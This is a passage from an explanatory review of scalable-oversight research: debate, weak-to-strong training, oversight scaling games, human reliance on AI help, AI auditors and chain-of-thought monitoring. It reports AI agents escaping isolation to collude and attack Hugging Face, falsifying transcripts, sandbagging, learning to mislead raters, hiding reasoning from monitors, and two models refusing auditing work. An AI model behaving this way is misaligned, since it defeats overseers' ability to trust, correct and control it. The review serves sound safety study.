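A more basic problem is that the answer key also determines which critiques the strong model learns from. Jin and colleagues present the method for cases where reliable labels may be unavailable, but its fourth step requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. With that knowledge, a developer could train the strong model directly on its own correct answers. The results don't compare the method with this alternative, so they don't show how much the weak critic adds.

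### How oversight changes as the gap grows

An experiment at one gap reveals little about a wider one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many models play both sides of four games between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat the oversight. They rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where the overseer's chance of winning is:

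1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They fitted lines to estimate how skill in each role rises with general ability. Their theory allows skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, and to stop rising once it plays as well as possible.

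- In **Mafia**, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion.
- In **Debate**, a judge chooses between two debaters.
- In **Backdoor Code**, a model hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer inspects the code.
- In **Wargames**, a model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

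| Game | Estimated success with a general gap of 400 points | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, the overseers faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, the attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escaping systems hardly did |

These estimates assume that developers can divide the gap into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Dividing the gap helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the overall chance. Suppose a game is fair between models of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.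 A single step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, but only 6% of the time together. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. Dividing the same gap into three steps lowers the overall chance to 56%.

A judge who tossed a coin in Debate would score 50%, while an overseer who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. The much higher figure for Debate therefore doesn't show that oversight worked far better there. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers did better mainly by producing more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to notice than those written by less capable models, which makes the result less alarming.

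Engels and colleagues played only single-step games and calculated the results for multiple steps, assuming that their fitted lines continue and that each step succeeds or fails independently. The steps may not be independent, because an overseer that misses a problem might pass it on to the next. The games are also far from real oversight. Backdoors were often obvious to people, and the Wargames narrator kept inventing the same scientist, who appeared as the AI system's target in 12% of the transcripts. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts. The comparison between games is more useful, since it suggests that the effect of a growing gap depends on whether extra ability helps the overseer or the opponent more.

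### What the stand-ins leave out

As judges, models make different mistakes from people. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judged debates more accurately than the best model did. The model judges also favoured longer arguments and were swayed by the order of the arguments, so the researchers capped their length and showed each debate twice, once in each order. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, experiments with model judges may underestimate how much debate would help people.

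They may also overestimate it. People can get tired or arrive with strong opinions, and Michael and colleagues point out that judges had no opinions to defend about an unfamiliar story. In weak-to-strong training, a large model trained on a great deal of human writing may predict and copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. On the other hand, a model judge may share mistakes with the model it supervises, as Goel and colleagues found for capable models in general.

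Known answers can influence an experiment even when they aren't used directly in training. In full sandwiching, researchers change the method after each failure and try again, so the final method depends partly on the experts' grades. Bowman and colleagues want methods that work on the first attempt, and planned for participants in later studies to practise on a different task from the one used in the test. Khan and colleagues were stricter in some respects, because they didn't use the right answers to tune the debaters or select human judges. They tuned the debaters by how often they won, and selected judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. But they included only questions on which every reader with enough time had chosen the same answer, and questions about a policy plan or a research programme rarely have such clear answers.

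Finally, the strong models in these experiments had little reason or ability to deceive. When Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue for a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Skilled people who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used models whose training had encouraged honesty, which may have made the models worse at defending falsehoods. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but they could not train the many commercial models they tested, so they instructed the models to behave that way instead.

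A model that lies on instruction is also different from one that behaves well only while being tested. Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching was not designed to expose such a model, but expected milder forms of the behaviour to appear first, when researchers could still study them safely. Cotra also argued that if a method had worked without using experts' knowledge, in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, it would probably keep working just beyond the level of the best experts. This is reasonable if a model's behaviour depends only on the task. But a model that behaved well only while experts could grade its work would pass at every level where researchers could test it.

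## How people use AI help when they check

The argument for amplified oversight holds only if people judge better with AI help than without it. Whether they do depends on how good the help is and whether they follow it at the right times. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong advice when one would have done better alone, and under-reliance means ignoring or rejecting correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes good reliance as trust that matches how reliable the system is in the given situation. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where people and AI together judge better than either does alone.

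### How an average can hide missed errors

Suppose a reviewer has to say whether each of 100 programs works, and an assistant gives the right verdict on 80 of them.

| Programs judged correctly | Assistant right (80) | Assistant wrong (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Reviewer with assistant | 72 | 4 | 76 |

The help raises the reviewer's accuracy by ten points, but the reviewer now corrects four of the assistant's mistakes instead of ten. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about fact-checking research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) warned that a promising average can hide this kind of harm.

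The assistant alone would have scored 80, more than the pair, so a developer who only wanted accurate verdicts could leave the reviewer out. The reviewer is mainly valuable for correcting the assistant's mistakes before they reach training, and with help the reviewer makes fewer than half as many of those corrections. Counting only corrections would also be misleading, because a reviewer who rejected every verdict would catch every mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends testing both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

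### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking, which is hard for people but usually has a clear answer. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and specially trained raters decided which were accurate. They compared ordinary online raters with an AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now out of date. The AI checks a sentence in five steps.

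1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations.
4. It explains whether they support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

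People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People's vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | Not used |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

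This routing gives 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 correct verdicts out of 1,918, or 89.3%, which is better than people or the AI alone. It works because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

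Routing also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of them were in the group that no person reviewed.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This could easily have backfired, because the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row.

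| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanations and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The quotations helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can find a useful passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the passage may still draw the right one. Adding the AI's explanations and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but raters over-relied on it so much when it was wrong that overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. This happened even though the interface warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading.

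Verdicts were most harmful when shown with other information. A verdict shown with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, while the drop from a verdict shown alone was too small to distinguish from chance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

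Another group of raters saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This prevented over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They may have ignored the reports, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about debate with trained debaters.

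The researchers tested what the quotations could add to routing by collecting enough new ratings for a majority vote. People with the quotations got 84.5% of the 280 sentences right, which raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%. Comparing this with the earlier 89.3% somewhat overstates the benefit of the quotations, because people who had taken part before could return, and some were more experienced by then.

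A later round suggests how much this experience mattered. Raters from the same pool, working without help, now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. With routing, total accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations, so the benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Testing the assistant only once, on new raters, would not have revealed that it later stopped helping.

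Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. With this incentive, the accuracy of raters without AI help rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's explanations and verdicts still over-relied on them.

### What people can correct, and what help takes away

Shi and colleagues asked whether these results extend to other kinds of oversight. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, whether an AI system's message is deceptive, or which of two replies a user preferred. Three people judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two forms of help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three.

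Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, but they got different sets of items right.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because on these items people could correct the model. They call the 15.5% the risk, because on these items a person's wrong answer would replace the model's correct one. A perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either the person or the model had it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. In general, its lead over the more accurate of the two equals the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. If the person and the model make all the same mistakes, both are zero and the router has no lead.

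By this measure, people add more than a second model does. On the test items, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for one choosing between people and either model. The two models' mistakes were more correlated with each other than with people's, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that capable models tend to share errors. These results are a reason to keep people involved even when a second model is more accurate than they are.

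In one form of help, Sonnet suggested three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers hid Sonnet's confidence and put the answers in random order so that people would not simply take the first. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the items that Sonnet alone got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The opportunity, meaning the share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong, therefore shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1% (20.6% of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong). With this help, a perfect router could have reached only about 72.4% accuracy.

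In the other form, Gemini divided each task into parts, answered those it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone was 21.8% instead of 36.2%. People often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

For example, in one item, a user had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three raters who worked without help chose it. Sonnet called the movie question out of place, and all three raters who saw its comments chose the other reply. Their choice was understandable, since none of them could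 see the earlier conversation, where the movie had presumably come up, but the help still replaced three independent opinions with the model's.

Shi and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as causal. They collected the ratings for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. They also judged whether the model was wrong by the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the advice it gave raters. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it helped raters. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern, which makes the results more convincing, but the results don't give a reliable estimate of how much damage the help did.

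Two small technical faults could also have changed the conclusions, but the researchers corrected them before reporting their results. One set of questions had about seven unassisted votes per item but only about three assisted ones, because it included some unassisted answers from before the researchers built their rating platform. Larger groups vote more accurately, so this imbalance made the AI's help look worse than it was. On the cultural questions, the program that read the answers rejected about a quarter of the unassisted ones because of their format, which made Gemini's help look better than it was.

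### Why routing often fails

A large opportunity helps little unless developers can tell which items to give to people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources. Even the routing rule that did best on the test for each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better single source for every item.

The models were often confident when they were wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on confidence kept its answer even though people had the right one. Sending more items to people corrected more of the models' mistakes but also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones.

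An earlier study of 1,886 items, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found little to gain from routing some items to people. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% with the best routing, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People scored 49.9%, and they were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. On tasks that involved spotting deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Routing therefore failed on tasks that are very important for oversight, even though people and the model tended to notice different kinds of deception.

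### Arguments for both answers

Jain and colleagues hid the AI's verdict from some raters, but a person overseeing an AI system will often know its verdict. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants knew the AI's verdict. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They made a first guess, questioned an old OpenAI model and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

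People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference overall. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often, without a matching loss in accuracy when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with model judges, but those judges also rejected more right answers.

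In 72 conversations, a person reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. A model that made the same mistake consistently would give them fewer such clues.

### Research that confirms the model's answer

The other experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer (these were right 75% of the time), and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. For example, the list for a Lojban translation included looking up the words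 that differed between the two options.

The lists of suggested questions did not help. People scored 73% with them and 74% without them. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the lists did slightly worse. The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer but also changed the instructions.

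In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research still helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms several true claims in a long answer may become more confident in a false conclusion.

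Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have brought people's scores closer to the model's own 75%, raising those of the weakest researchers and lowering those of the strongest. This is only a possibility, because the group had just ten people and was not part of the randomised comparison.

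### Why the studies disagree

How much AI help improves people's checking depends a lot on how they compare with the AI without help. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Jain and colleagues' routing selected a set of sentences on which people were better than the AI. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people did little better than chance, so people had little knowledge to help them reject a wrong answer.

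Help can also raise accuracy without making people better at catching errors. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from accepting good suggestions. Such help is useful for getting accurate labels today, but it gives little assurance that people will find a system's mistakes when they need to.

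The assistant also has to give people something they lack. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker could search the web and return verbatim quotations. Shi and colleagues' assistants could not search, and on one set of factual questions, people who saw Sonnet's three suggestions scored 26.3 points lower than people without help.

This kind of help suits fact-checking because a short quotation can settle whether a claim is true. Deception is harder to divide into checkable parts. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break tasks into smaller questions, accuracy improved on some factual and reading tasks but was 0% on a small sample of deception tasks. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

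Skilled raters may gain less from the same assistant, as the later rounds of fact-checking suggest. But they can still improve on what an AI produces, as the contractors did when they removed some of CriticGPT's false claims. The task matters too. The law students who reviewed default judgments had a checklist of exactly what to look for, whereas a rater deciding whether an answer is "good" has no such guide.

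### Changing what people see, and when

Several changes to the interface have reduced over-reliance, usually with a drawback. In the fact-checking experiments, showing raters evidence without a verdict had the best results, but raters took longer with every form of help than they did alone. Contrasting explanations, which argue for different answers, reduced over-reliance in earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues but increased under-reliance.

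Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring an initial decision before the AI's answer appears. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less than interfaces that took less effort. This preference may matter little to a company that can tell its raters which interface to use, but it matters more for a programming tool, whose users can switch the feature off.

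Asking people to decide before they see the AI's help is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues did this in both experiments, and people still became more confident in wrong answers. The experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so over-reliance might have been worse without it.

The order in which people see the evidence and the verdict may also matter. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw quotations without a verdict had to reach their own conclusion, whereas the freelancers knew the model's conclusion before they began looking for evidence. Nobody has compared the two orders on the same questions, so the difference in results could come from the tasks instead. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both evidence-first help and initial decisions on answers where the model is confident but wrong, since routing by confidence would never send those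 answers to a person.

### Losing the skill to check

Over months or years, AI help may also change how well people can check without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators practise a task less as a machine does more of it, and so are less prepared when the machine fails.

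This could happen to a code reviewer in several ways. A reviewer who rarely reads a program closely loses practice in spotting errors and may lose track of how the code works. A newcomer may never learn to spot errors at all. A person who approves one request after another can also stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. They warn that such careless approvals could become training data and produce systems that are harder to oversee.

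Their paper reviews other people's research and contains no new data. Some of its evidence is developers' own accounts, and some comes from tasks unlike rating, such as writing essays. This evidence makes the concern plausible but doesn't show how quickly raters lose skill or whether every kind of help has this effect. In the fact-checking experiments, raters improved between rounds because they practised the task and because some did similar work for other teams. But many of them had worked without help or had to weigh evidence themselves, so their improvement doesn't show what would happen to people who spent years approving an AI's verdicts.

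Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, and giving people regular practice in the underlying work. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that teach raters as well as help them. Developers could check whether raters' skills are declining by regularly having them judge some items with known answers without AI help, and comparing the results over time.

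## Helpers that are wrong, or that gain by misleading

Most of the assistants in the experiments on people's use of AI help made ordinary mistakes and had nothing to gain from them. But the argument for amplified oversight assumes that training can reward help that is true over help that is merely convincing. Suppose a critic's review of the program that drops a customer record when two records share a timestamp leads the reviewer to approve it. This could have happened in four ways.

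- **Honest error:** The critic has learned a false rule about equal timestamps and reports that line 412 is correct.
- **Rewarded persuasion:** Raters have rewarded confident, detailed reviews, so the critic writes one whether or not it has checked the code.
- **Unfaithful rationale:** The critic approves the program because it resembles code that raters usually like, then gives other reasons.
- **Withheld flaw:** The critic detects the bug and leaves it out.

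The reviewer sees a plausible review in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, making the critic better informed would fix the honest error but might make the persuasive review harder to see through.

### Errors by AI analysts

Honest errors are hardest to catch when there is too much material for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They used AI models heavily, at a value of roughly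 $400,000 in fees, and delegated much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

The investigators allowed for some of this unreliability. Their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories. When they told OpenAI about gaps in their transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their last visit that it was an agent's name. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish thirty of these word for word. Readers can examine the published excerpts, but can't check whether the AI analysts overlooked a more important one.

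*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects METR's warnings about the errors that may remain. One analyst model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI had also used GPT-5.6 Sol for some of the agents in the test, so the analyst may have shared blind spots with the agents it studied. METR said its method would not have been reliable if the analysts had been deceptive. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. These problems do little to weaken a finding that thousands of messages support, such as that the agents cooperated, but they cast more doubt on any claim that something did not happen.

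Hall and Thompson measured AI auditors' error rates on transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of those of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to perform badly, so auditors might do worse on models that sandbag unprompted. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts.

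A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of these, along with 5% of the 9,900 innocent ones, or 495. People then have to read 575 transcripts to find 80 real cases, and 20 more cases are among the transcripts nobody reads. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. In this example, the estimate would be:

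share that misbehaves = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

With 5.75% of transcripts flagged, this gives the right answer, 1%. But it depends on knowing the auditor's error rates. If the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were really 5.5%, the auditor would flag about 6.2% of them, and the estimate would be 1.7%. So developers would have to keep measuring the auditor's error rates on cases that people have checked.

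### An assistant whose answers people can test

METR's analysts mostly interpreted a record, and a person can confirm their interpretations only by going back to the record. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an assistant that answers questions about another model's behaviour with experiments that people can run. The research organisation Transluce plans to build this assistant, which would work in three steps.

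1. It turns a question in ordinary language into a short program that tests the model.
2. It finds data that should make the program return a particular result.
3. A person runs the program on that data and examines what comes out.

In Steinhardt's main example, the assistant looks for kinds of task on which a model sandbags. To test a kind of task, the program generates 20 tasks of that kind and gives each to the model twice, once with a label saying that it is part of a safety evaluation. A second model scores the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the answers to the labelled tasks average more than 1.5 points lower than the others, the program counts this as sandbagging.

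The same set-up would supply the training data. Transluce would generate many varied programs of this kind, run them, and train the assistant to predict some of their outputs from others. No person has to rate the assistant's predictions, so the assistant cannot earn a reward by sounding convincing. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong", because running a program shows what it returns. The broader hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question can be written as such a program.

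But a program can return a correct result that doesn't answer the question, just as a Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem. The model may write worse code under the safety label because it becomes more cautious, without hiding any ability. The scoring model may also be biased. Searching for striking results also turns up flukes. If chance alone produced a gap above 1.5 points for 2% of task types, an assistant that tried 200 types would find about four that falsely suggested sandbagging. A person could expose most of these flukes by rerunning the program on new tasks.

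The proposal also suits some questions better than others. An experiment can show how a model tends to behave now, but somebody still has to read the messages to learn which agent first found Hugging Face's credentials in July.

### When training rewards persuasion

The clearest experiment on rewarded persuasion is a few years old and used small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at misleading people when nobody intends it to. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers.

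In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of several thousand words and wrote an argument for its answer. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard programming problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The 35 people who judged the passage questions were experienced readers, and the ten who judged programs were students who knew Python. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

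For the passage questions, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

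| | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward from chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that training had worked. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column can't be due to the model failing different questions.

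Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Training had made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before, the arguments often contradicted themselves and some of the evidence was nonsense. Incorrect programs also became more tangled, so raters relied on quick tests instead of following the logic, and the programs often passed those tests.

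Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. But rewarding correctness is not always enough to keep work easy to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained models this way on school mathematics, people became worse at judging the solutions.

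The experiment has several limitations. The reward for programs came from a simulation of the raters, although it agreed with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). A developer with a better set of tests would not have created this incentive. With only ten raters, the increase in errors on programs was barely significant. The models had about seven billion parameters, and raters gave only a verdict on the whole output, under tight time limits. Raters who had more time or gave more detailed feedback might have been harder to mislead. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism requires only a reward that shares the raters' weaknesses, regardless of the model's size.

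This applies directly to AI help, because the arguments in the passage task were a kind of help that told raters which answer to choose and why. Training a critic on raters' opinions of its critiques would create the same incentive. That is why it mattered that the contractors who ranked CriticGPT's critiques knew about a planted bug, and that DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether reported problems were real. Wen and colleagues point out that most experiments with AI help for raters had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

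The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. In earlier work, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. One possible explanation for the difference is that the model in this experiment had no internal record of misleading anyone. It had drifted towards outputs that raters approve, and may have represented wrong programs in much the same way as right ones. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

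### Correct explanations that are not the real reasons

A rationale can be correct and easy to check without being faithful. A faithful rationale reports the reasoning that led to the answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is below the bank's minimum. A reviewer can check both figures and confirm that the rejection follows the rules. But the model may have rejected the application because of the applicant's district, then looked for a rule the applicant failed to meet. If it approves people from other districts who fail to meet the same rule, it is discriminating, even though each of its explanations is true.

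Faithfulness matters when the reviewer can't check the answer independently and has to rely on how the model reached it. It also matters when the reviewer wants to predict how the model will behave in other cases, or to find out whether the model is trying to do something it shouldn't. It doesn't matter if the reviewer only wants to know whether a mathematical proof is valid.

For this purpose, developers read the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Its usefulness depends on its monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), following earlier work, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a model's actions. The property may be an influence (why the model gave an answer) or a process (which steps it took). This distinction helps explain how monitoring can fail even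 when a model can't do a task without writing out its working. The bank's model may need to write out its arithmetic, which lets a monitor follow the process, but it doesn't need to write that the district influenced it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning as an imperfect addition to other safety methods, and warned that the opportunity might not last. Tests soon supported the recommendation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models could generally be monitored this way, though not perfectly, and were usually easier to monitor when they wrote longer reasoning.

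In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what appeared in their written reasoning when asked to change it. This is encouraging because it suggests that they might also be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but more training after the first stage reduced it.

By November, the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how different stages of development change two abilities. The first is solving problems without writing any working, which leaves less to read. This ability improves as the first stage of training makes a model better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's design. The second is controlling what the working contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase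 this control, which is hard to reconcile with the hopeful trend from March. Jeffrey Wang and the other researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning need not do so. They still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their working.

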